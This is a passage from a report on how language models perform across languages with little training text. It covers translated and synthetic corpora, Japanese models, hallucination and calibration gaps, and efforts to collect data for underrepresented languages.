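Translation can add text in a language without using original text in it, provided a system can write that language. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. The Maltese portion is 182 times as large as the Maltese text in HPLT 3.0, one of the largest open collections of ordinary web text.

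They then trained models with about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using either translated text or ordinary text from an earlier HPLT collection. On standard tests in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations matched the final score of those trained on ordinary text after only 28 billion tokens. After 100 billion tokens, they scored about 15% higher.

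Idahl and colleagues point out that the English source may explain the whole gain. The English pages they translated had passed a stricter quality filter than the ordinary text. Filtering the ordinary text just as strictly would have been a fairer test of translation, though in a small language it might leave very little to train on. They also trained each model only once and did not test the smallest languages, where translated text adds most.

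The tests probably also favour translated text. Many are translations from English, so their questions cover the kinds of topics found on English pages. Idahl and colleagues compared the content of test questions with the training pages and found that the closest pages were more often translated ones.

Models trained on ordinary Norwegian text, however, did better throughout training on tests written in Norwegian, which involved completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. Models trained on translated text did better later in training on Norwegian versions of two English tests, one on common sense and one on elementary science. Idahl and colleagues recommend using both kinds of text.

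Translated text can also have an unnatural style. The earlier example 昨日、先生に会いました。お元気そうでした。 means "I met the professor yesterday. She looked well." A system translating that English sentence into Japanese might write:

私は昨日、教授に会いました。彼女は元気そうでした。
*Watashi wa kinō, kyōju ni aimashita. Kanojo wa genki-sō deshita.*

This is grammatical, but it adds words for "I" and "she" that a Japanese writer would normally leave out and drops the respectful prefix. A model trained on billions of such sentences may learn to write the same way.

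Multiple-choice tests don't detect this problem. In Swedish, Idahl and colleagues found almost no difference in test scores between models trained on the output of three translation systems, although people had rated the systems' translations very differently. When a language model judged the fluency of the trained models' own writing in five languages, its ranking matched the quality of the translations. It rated the models trained on translations at least as fluent as those trained on ordinary text, but human raters preferred the models trained on ordinary text in five of six languages. The human result is preliminary because it rests on only 482 judgements, half of them in Swedish.

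Text that a model writes directly in the target language can still draw on English content. For *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) built 540 billion tokens of synthetic text in ten Indian languages. About 70% was new text that models wrote based on English documents, and another 10% was direct translation. To add local content, they selected documents about India and wrote descriptions of imaginary Indian people to guide the writing. They report that a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the synthetic text performed nearly as well as one trained on real text.

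### Mixing in English

The simplest way to extend a small corpus is to add untranslated English text. In *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), Jeha, Sedova and colleagues at Apple trained models on a fixed set of 200 million Arabic tokens, repeated up to 100 times, and added new English text in some runs. They then estimated how much unique Arabic text a model trained only on Arabic would need to perform equally well.

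| Parameters | Value of adding English, by loss | Value by score on a science test |
|---|---|---|
| 380 million | 2.1 times the Arabic text | 2.0 times |
| 600 million | 2.6 times | 3.1 times |
| 1.43 billion | 3.2 times | 8.1 times |

Adding English text keeps the model from memorising the small Arabic corpus, which lowers the model's loss. The English text also contains facts about science that 200 million Arabic tokens may lack, which probably explains the larger effect on the test. The best mixture for the largest model was only about 10% Arabic.

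After further tuning of the training settings, mixed training was estimated to be worth as much on the science test as having 13.4 times the Arabic text. This estimate comes from a fitted curve and looks too high. In a direct comparison, the best mixed model came within 0.6 points of a model trained on 2 billion different Arabic tokens, which suggests a multiple just under 10. The test was also machine-translated from English, so it did not measure what the model had learned about the Arab world. The mixed runs could also use much more computation, up to 97 billion tokens for the largest model compared with 20 billion for Arabic alone. Jeha and colleagues justify this by assuming that the developer is short of Arabic text, not computing power.

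Kiyomaru and colleagues' results also suggest that larger models benefit more from added English text. Adding English worked less well than repeating Japanese for their smallest model, but better for the two larger ones. Task training removed most of the difference, perhaps because repeating 9 billion tokens eight times reflects a much milder shortage of text than repeating 200 million tokens 100 times.

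A dictionary can help a model connect the two languages. In *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026) replaced words in English training text with their translations, without correcting the grammar. With Japanese, "The cat drank the milk" might become "The 猫 drank the 牛乳". Like other text that switches between languages, this should help the model learn that "milk" and 牛乳 mean the same thing.

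They tested this in eight languages. With 345 million tokens of German, a model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 35.7 on German tests when trained on German alone, 43.5 with English added and 44.5 with words replaced as well. Most of the gain came from adding English. Replacing words also lowered the model's English average from 56.2 to 54.5, but not when they replaced words only in pages on relevant subjects. The method's main advantage is that it needs no translation system, only dictionaries, which they took from Wiktionary. Wiktionary has translations for more than 4,400 languages.

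### Models built in Japan

Developers in Japan have also trained large models from scratch. LLM-jp's list of Japanese models includes two from 2024: its own LLM-jp-3 172B, and Sarashina2-8x70B, which has 465 billion parameters and comes from the company SB Intuitions. People often call such models Japanese, although most of their training text is usually English.

The Japanese share, which Takase and Honda put at 36% for LLM-jp-3, is probably much smaller in the next LLM-jp series. NII, the national institute that runs the project, reports in *Release of New Japanese LLMs, "LLM-jp-4 8B" and "LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B"* that its source corpus has 19.5 trillion tokens, of which 17.8 trillion are English and about 0.7 trillion Japanese. It used 10.5 trillion tokens for pretraining. Even if these included all the Japanese text once, Japanese would make up only about 7% of them. The supply of Japanese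 text has not grown as fast as training runs have, so a developer who wants a generally capable model has to train it mostly on other data.

NII compared its models with others on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, using GPT-5.4 to grade the answers out of 10.

| Model | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 7.54 | 7.79 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 7.33 | 7.85 |
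| GPT-4o | 7.29 | 7.69 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.14 | 7.69 |

The Japanese models lead by more in Japanese than in English, as one would expect if their extra Japanese training helped. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and on a broader set of tests NII found its models only comparable to GPT OSS 20B and Qwen 3 8B in Japanese. LLMC, the NII centre that develops the models, reports in *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026) that improved post-training made an updated series, released in September, better at mathematics and science.

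Other developers in Japan still start from foreign models. In November 2026, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced Namazu Small, a 30-billion-parameter model built by continual pretraining from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. Its average test score is higher than that of an NVIDIA model four times its size, according to the Japanese news report *サカナAI、300億パラメータの「Namazu Small」 4倍規模のNVIDIAモデルも試験平均で上回る* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Sakana also plans to train a model called Sawara from scratch and release a first version in 2027, according to *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (EconoTimes, 2026).

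The adapted GPT-OSS Swallow 120B has the closest published comparison with leading commercial models. It scored 0.916 out of 1 on the Japanese MT-Bench, against 0.906 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.897 for GPT-5.1. Its developers caution that the best models now get nearly the same scores on this test. Both commercial models date from late 2025, and their successors are considerably stronger.

Small Japanese models may no longer have an advantage even in knowledge of Japan. Takase and Honda measure Japanese training by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of Japanese tokens it was trained on. By this measure, a commercial model with a trillion parameters and 150 billion Japanese tokens would have had about 20 times as much Japanese training as Sarashina2.2 3B. Commercial developers do not publish these numbers, and the link between this measure and test scores may not hold for such large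 models. If the link does hold, the largest models could know more about Japan than a small Japanese model, even if Japanese is only a tiny share of their training text.

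## What the differences mean for speakers

Test scores measure how often a model is wrong in a language, but not whether its users can tell which answers are wrong. Most leading models now work well for Japanese speakers. People whose language has very little text may get answers that are fluent but wrong, or may not use AI at all.

### Invented facts

A hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement that is false or has no support in the text the model was given. Models don't always hallucinate more in languages with less training text.

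The broadest comparison comes from ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*. They put about 51,000 questions in 30 languages to 11 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. A separate model, the detector, compared each answer with a Wikipedia article and marked the tokens it judged to be hallucinated. Because the detector makes mistakes, the researchers corrected its count:

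$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{P \times H}{R \times N}$$

*H* is the number of tokens the detector marked, *P* is the share of those marks that are right, *R* is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector marks, and *N* is the total number of tokens. If the detector marks 1,000 of 10,000 tokens and 70% of its marks are right, it has found 700 hallucinated tokens. If those are 87.5% of all the hallucinated tokens, the total is 800, a rate of 8%.

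The rates ranged from 5.8% in Sindhi to 16.8% in Hebrew and did not correlate with the amount of web text in each language. Sindhi's low rate doesn't mean that its speakers got good answers, because the models wrote less in languages they handled poorly and the study did not measure how much they left out. The Sindhi figure is also uncertain because ul Islam and colleagues had people check the detector in only five languages, all of which have plenty of text.

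*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) found a much clearer pattern on an easier task. The study tested five open models with questions about Wikipedia articles that contained the answers word for word. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the study's detector found at least one hallucinated token.

| Language | Qwen 3 0.6B | Qwen 3 14B | Gemma 3 12B | Cogito 32B | Cogito 70B |
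|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| German | 17% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Danish | 52% | 12% | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Icelandic | 60% | 26% | 27% | 18% | 19% |

Thoresen and Smart warn that the detector may raise more false alarms in smaller languages. Tokenizers also tend to split Icelandic words into more pieces, which gives the detector more chances to mark something. But the same detector marked 60% of one model's Icelandic answers and 18% of another's. False alarms cannot easily explain that difference, so at least some of the errors are probably real.

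### Confidence that does not match accuracy

A wrong answer does less harm if the model gives it a low probability, because software can then pass the question to a person. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Researchers often measure confidence as the probability a model gives to its chosen option. Chatbot users normally don't see this number, and it can differ from how sure the model sounds.

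*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open models tuned for automatic decisions, such as sorting customers' requests. It compared English with 13 other languages, not including Japanese, on matching questions. For each model, it found the confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, then applied that threshold to the other languages.

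| Language | Change in accuracy from English | Change in confidence from English | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 points | −0.9 points | 93.6% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy. If a company accepted 1,000 automatic answers in each language, about 50 would be wrong in English and 100 in Tamil. The company could set a stricter threshold for Tamil, but Tamil speakers would then wait for a person more often. Du and colleagues found that the stricter threshold would leave only 60% of Tamil requests above it, compared with 85% in English.

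Japanese can have this problem too, despite its large amount of text. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in eight families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group. For example, a group with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy has an error of 20 percentage points. The table gives results for two of the models on four-option questions.

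| Language | Llama 3: accuracy | Llama 3: calibration error | Aya: accuracy | Aya: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 4.6 | 57.4% | 20.7 |
| Portuguese | 50.4% | 10.5 | 53.5% | 27.3 |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 28.4 | 46.7% | 16.3 |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 23.8 | 31.3% | 32.0 |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 8.2 | 26.4% | 30.1 |

Llama 3's calibration error was six times as large in Japanese as in English, while Aya, which Cohere built for many languages, was better calibrated in Japanese than in English. A well-calibrated model can still answer poorly. Llama 3's calibration error was small in Yoruba because its low confidence matched its accuracy, which was barely better than guessing.

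Outside English, Llama 3 tended to be underconfident, whereas Du and colleagues found most of their models overconfident. Post-training may be one reason for such differences. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that post-training on examples in high-resource languages can make a model much more confident in low-resource languages with little or no gain in accuracy.

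Newer models can do better in languages other than English. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen 3 had an average error of 13.7 in those languages and 12.1 in English, compared with 21.2 and 15.8 for the previous version, Qwen 2.5. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on twice as much text and on 119 languages instead of 29, so wider coverage may have helped.

Safety training also works less evenly across languages.

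### Health, law and everyday advice

*How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025) tested how well models judge health claims. For officially authorised claims, accuracy was highest in English and closely related European languages. It was lower in several widely spoken non-European languages, especially those whose sentence structure differs most from that of English. Accuracy varied about as much between topics and sources as between languages, so an English speaker who asks about an obscure treatment may also get a poor answer.

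The training text may be part of the cause. *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (2025) notes that health pages in languages other than English are often of lower quality. A model could therefore learn a language well and still learn bad medical advice from pages written in it.

Some differences between languages are reasonable. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes a survey that asked language technology researchers and anthropologists whether a medical answer should depend only on scientific knowledge or also reflect the medical practices of the language's culture. The local answer is sometimes plainly better. Someone in Japan who asks how to call an ambulance needs 119, not the American 911.

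Legal questions depend even more on the country. A tenant who asks in Japanese about ending a lease probably needs to know Japanese law. A model that gives the same American rules in both English and Japanese is consistent but wrong for that tenant. Here too, language doesn't always show which country a person is asking about, since a Japanese speaker may live in California.

Models also give worse answers to open-ended questions in some languages. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) collected ten answers to each question from every model and had another model grade them. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently scored lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the grading model favored English, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The language of an answer did not affect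 its grade, so the Hindi answers seem to have been worse.

### Why users may not notice

A model can learn to write a language fluently without learning to read it accurately. Suppose a model summarises a medicine leaflet in good Icelandic but changes "a tablet every eight hours" to "a tablet every six hours". The sentence looks correct, so a reader has to check the leaflet to find the mistake, and people often ask for a summary because they can't read the original or don't have time.

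English and Japanese speakers can check a doubtful answer against many web pages in their own language. For someone whose language has few web pages, the model may be the only source in that language.

Developers may not notice the errors either. Global-MMLU covers 42 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and a translated test can make a model look better than it is. Du and colleagues gave models the same questions in a human translation and in one written by a language model. The models scored higher on the machine translation in all 23 comparisons. In Tamil reading comprehension, they scored 15.3 points below their English score with the human translation but only 6.2 points below it with the machine translation. Machine translations are probably easier for models because they stay closer to the English wording. A company that tests its product with machine translations could miss more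 than half of the gap for its Tamil users.

### Online text and who uses AI

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August, links these differences to economic development. It compares each language's share of web pages in Common Crawl with its share of the datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and data.

| Language | Share of web pages | Share of datasets |
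|---|---|---|
| English | 42.6% | 61.1% |
| French | 4.5% | 13.9% |
| Chinese | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| German | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Japanese | 5.7% | 2.7% |

By this count, English is even more dominant in prepared datasets than on the web, while Japanese's share of datasets is less than half its share of the web. Every dataset counts the same regardless of its size, so these figures are a poor measure of how much training text a language has.

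The World Bank reports that models score about 45 percentage points lower in 16 African languages than in English and French. This figure is out of date for the best models. It comes from IrokoBench, a benchmark first released in 2024, and averages strong and weak models together. The World Bank also states that ChatGPT recognises only 10% to 20% of sentences in Hausa, a major language of Nigeria. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's score of at least 65% on science questions in Hausa in 2024. According to a note in the same publication, the latest models are becoming much better in languages such as Mali's 13 official languages.

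Language models can work poorly for some speakers of a language even when it has plenty of training text. Most Arabic training text is in the formal standard language, which differs markedly from everyday speech. The World Bank cites a 2026 study by Basemah Alshemali in which replacing one key word in a formal sentence with its Egyptian equivalent lowered a leading model's accuracy from 94% to about 65%.

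In the World Bank blog post *How well does AI speak your language?*, the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler compares each language's number of speakers with its number of web pages. Languages of poorer countries have few pages for their number of speakers, even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. Mahler concludes that AI is often least useful where other sources of knowledge are hardest to reach.

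People in those countries also use AI much less. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries in May 2025. Language is only one possible reason. In low-income countries, a mobile package with 5 gigabytes of data costs more than 15% of the average person's budget, and fewer than 5% of people had basic digital skills in 2023.

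*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, tries to isolate the effect of language on AI use. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries the paper classes as having a low-resource main language, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age reduced the gap to 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of its original size. By this estimate, AI use in those countries would rise from about 10% to 12% if their main languages had more text. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.8 points, and the adjusted gap did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025.

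The estimate is weaker still because the researchers gave each country one label based on its dominant language. Nigeria and Mali count as high-resource, presumably because of English and French, although many people there mainly speak Hausa, Yoruba or Bambara. Indonesia counts as low-resource even though the paper lists Indonesian as a mid-resource language. The study is reasonable evidence that language matters for adoption, but its estimate of how much is unreliable.

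### A Japanese speaker and a Bambara speaker

Japanese speakers can use leading commercial models that answer general questions almost as well in Japanese as in English, or one of several models built in Japan. Developers can test their products on Japanese exams and on questions about Japanese culture. The remaining problems are mostly narrow, such as gaps in local knowledge, the wrong level of politeness, and poor calibration in some smaller models.

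Language models are far less reliable for Bambara speakers in Mali, because there is very little Bambara text online. Those who write it in the N'Ko alphabet also pay for many more tokens. The UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* calls this combination of higher costs and lower reliability a "double tax" on speakers of low-resource languages.

Many Malians can avoid part of the problem by using French. Those who can't are likely to have less schooling, and may also have the most trouble reading an answer in any language. A spoken service would help them more than an improved written one. Viamo, a phone information company, offers a service in several countries that lets people call a local number from a basic phone, ask a question aloud and hear an answer. But speech systems need recordings, and the World Bank reports that most African languages have less than 10 hours of clearly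 licensed, usable audio.

### Machine-written text in small languages

Poor machine translation can reduce the quality of a language's training text. A website owner can translate thousands of pages at almost no cost, without knowing the language. Crawlers collect the pages, and the next model is trained on text that contains their errors. If people use that model to translate more pages, the errors can spread further.

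Badly translated pages affect small languages most because those languages have little other text. If someone publishes 2,000 such pages in a language with 1,000 good ones, two thirds of its pages are bad. The same 2,000 pages would make up about 0.001% of the Japanese corpus that Okazaki and colleagues built. Developers also have fewer tools for filtering text in a small language, and often no colleague who can read it.

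Greenlandic has fewer than 60,000 speakers. Kenneth Wehr, who managed the Greenlandic Wikipedia, found that people who did not speak the language had written nearly all its articles, many with machine translation. He asked for the site to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed in 2025, Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review*. Wikipedia is one of the main sources of training text for many small languages, so developers had probably already trained models on some of these articles. Nobody has shown how much the articles harmed any model's Greenlandic.

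The World Bank warns of a related problem called model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer patterns in human writing. This could make them less useful to groups that already have little text. But in experiments by Kiyomaru and colleagues and by Idahl and colleagues, machine-written text improved models when the developers chose a capable system to write it and knew which text was synthetic. Neither condition holds when a crawler collects unlabelled translations in a language that no system writes well.

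### Proposed responses

One approach is to rely on large multilingual models and cross-lingual transfer. The main objection is that speakers then depend on the priorities of a few distant companies. In tests by Du and colleagues, all eight models built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points in Tamil, while the other 17 models lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Tamil speakers can switch to another model, but they have no say in what text Alibaba uses.

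Regional models give local developers more control. According to the World Bank, developers in Southeast Asia released 35 models for the region's languages between 2020 and 2024. Nearly 200 people from 15 countries worked on Latam-GPT, a Latin American model built on Meta's Llama 3. The Indian company Sarvam AI trained two models from scratch after a government programme gave it access to more than 4,000 high-end NVIDIA chips for six months.

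Few countries can afford this, and the World Bank advises most of them to adapt existing models instead. A regional model may also keep the weaknesses of the model it started from. Du and colleagues ran 81 training experiments and found that a few thousand examples in the target language reduced large losses. Examples beyond the first 2,000 or so helped less and less, and no amount they tried closed the gap completely. The experiments covered only training on specific tasks, so they don't show what continual pretraining on a large corpus would achieve.

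Other projects pay for data that any developer can use. In 2026, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* announced a joint commitment with partners including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, UNICEF and the African research network Masakhane. They aim to enable an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. The partners plan to build open datasets, create benchmarks, turn the data into working tools and protect privacy and consent.

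The commitment includes no spending figure and no standard for how well a tool must work to count towards the goal. A chatbot that gets half of all questions wrong in Bambara could arguably count. The planned benchmarks could prevent this if the partners publish a separate score and a minimum standard for each language.

If a community spends years recording its language and releases the data openly, a foreign company may build a product from the recordings and sell it back to the community. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, therefore shares its data under a licence intended to keep the benefits with Māori people. However, a developer with hundreds of languages to cover may leave out one whose data requires a separate negotiation.

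Malawi is trying a compromise. Its National Language Data Trust, a partnership between the World Bank and a Malawian research network, signed 15 agreements with media companies and government agencies. The high-quality audio available in Chichewa grew from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at a preliminary estimated cost of less than $10 an hour. That is under $100,000 for 10,000 hours, which is very little by the standards of AI development. Researchers can use the material for non-commercial work, and the trust plans to charge companies a subscription that would pay the people who created it. Whether companies will subscribe is not yet known. The method also depends on broadcasters with large archives, which many smaller languages lack.

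### Whether the gap will close by itself

The best models have improved so quickly that special efforts for less widely spoken languages may seem unnecessary. The Portulans Institute's *How will AI Impact the English Language’s Global Dominance?* suggests that models may eventually offer comparable quality in these languages. Claude models' recent progress in Yoruba supports this view. Users benefited without waiting for a Nigerian company to build its own model.

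But Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers and enough text and translators for developers to test models in it, so its progress is weak evidence about languages with much less text, such as Maasai, in which most of the WMT25 translations were unusable. Even the Portulans Institute's prediction depends on developers having more inclusive datasets, which someone still has to collect.

The Microsoft researchers go further and argue that no technical workaround can make up for missing data. This is somewhat too strong, since training on Hindi probably helps models with Bhojpuri. But for a language like Kalamang, which has no close relative with much text, new recordings and writing are likely to help more than waiting for the next general model.
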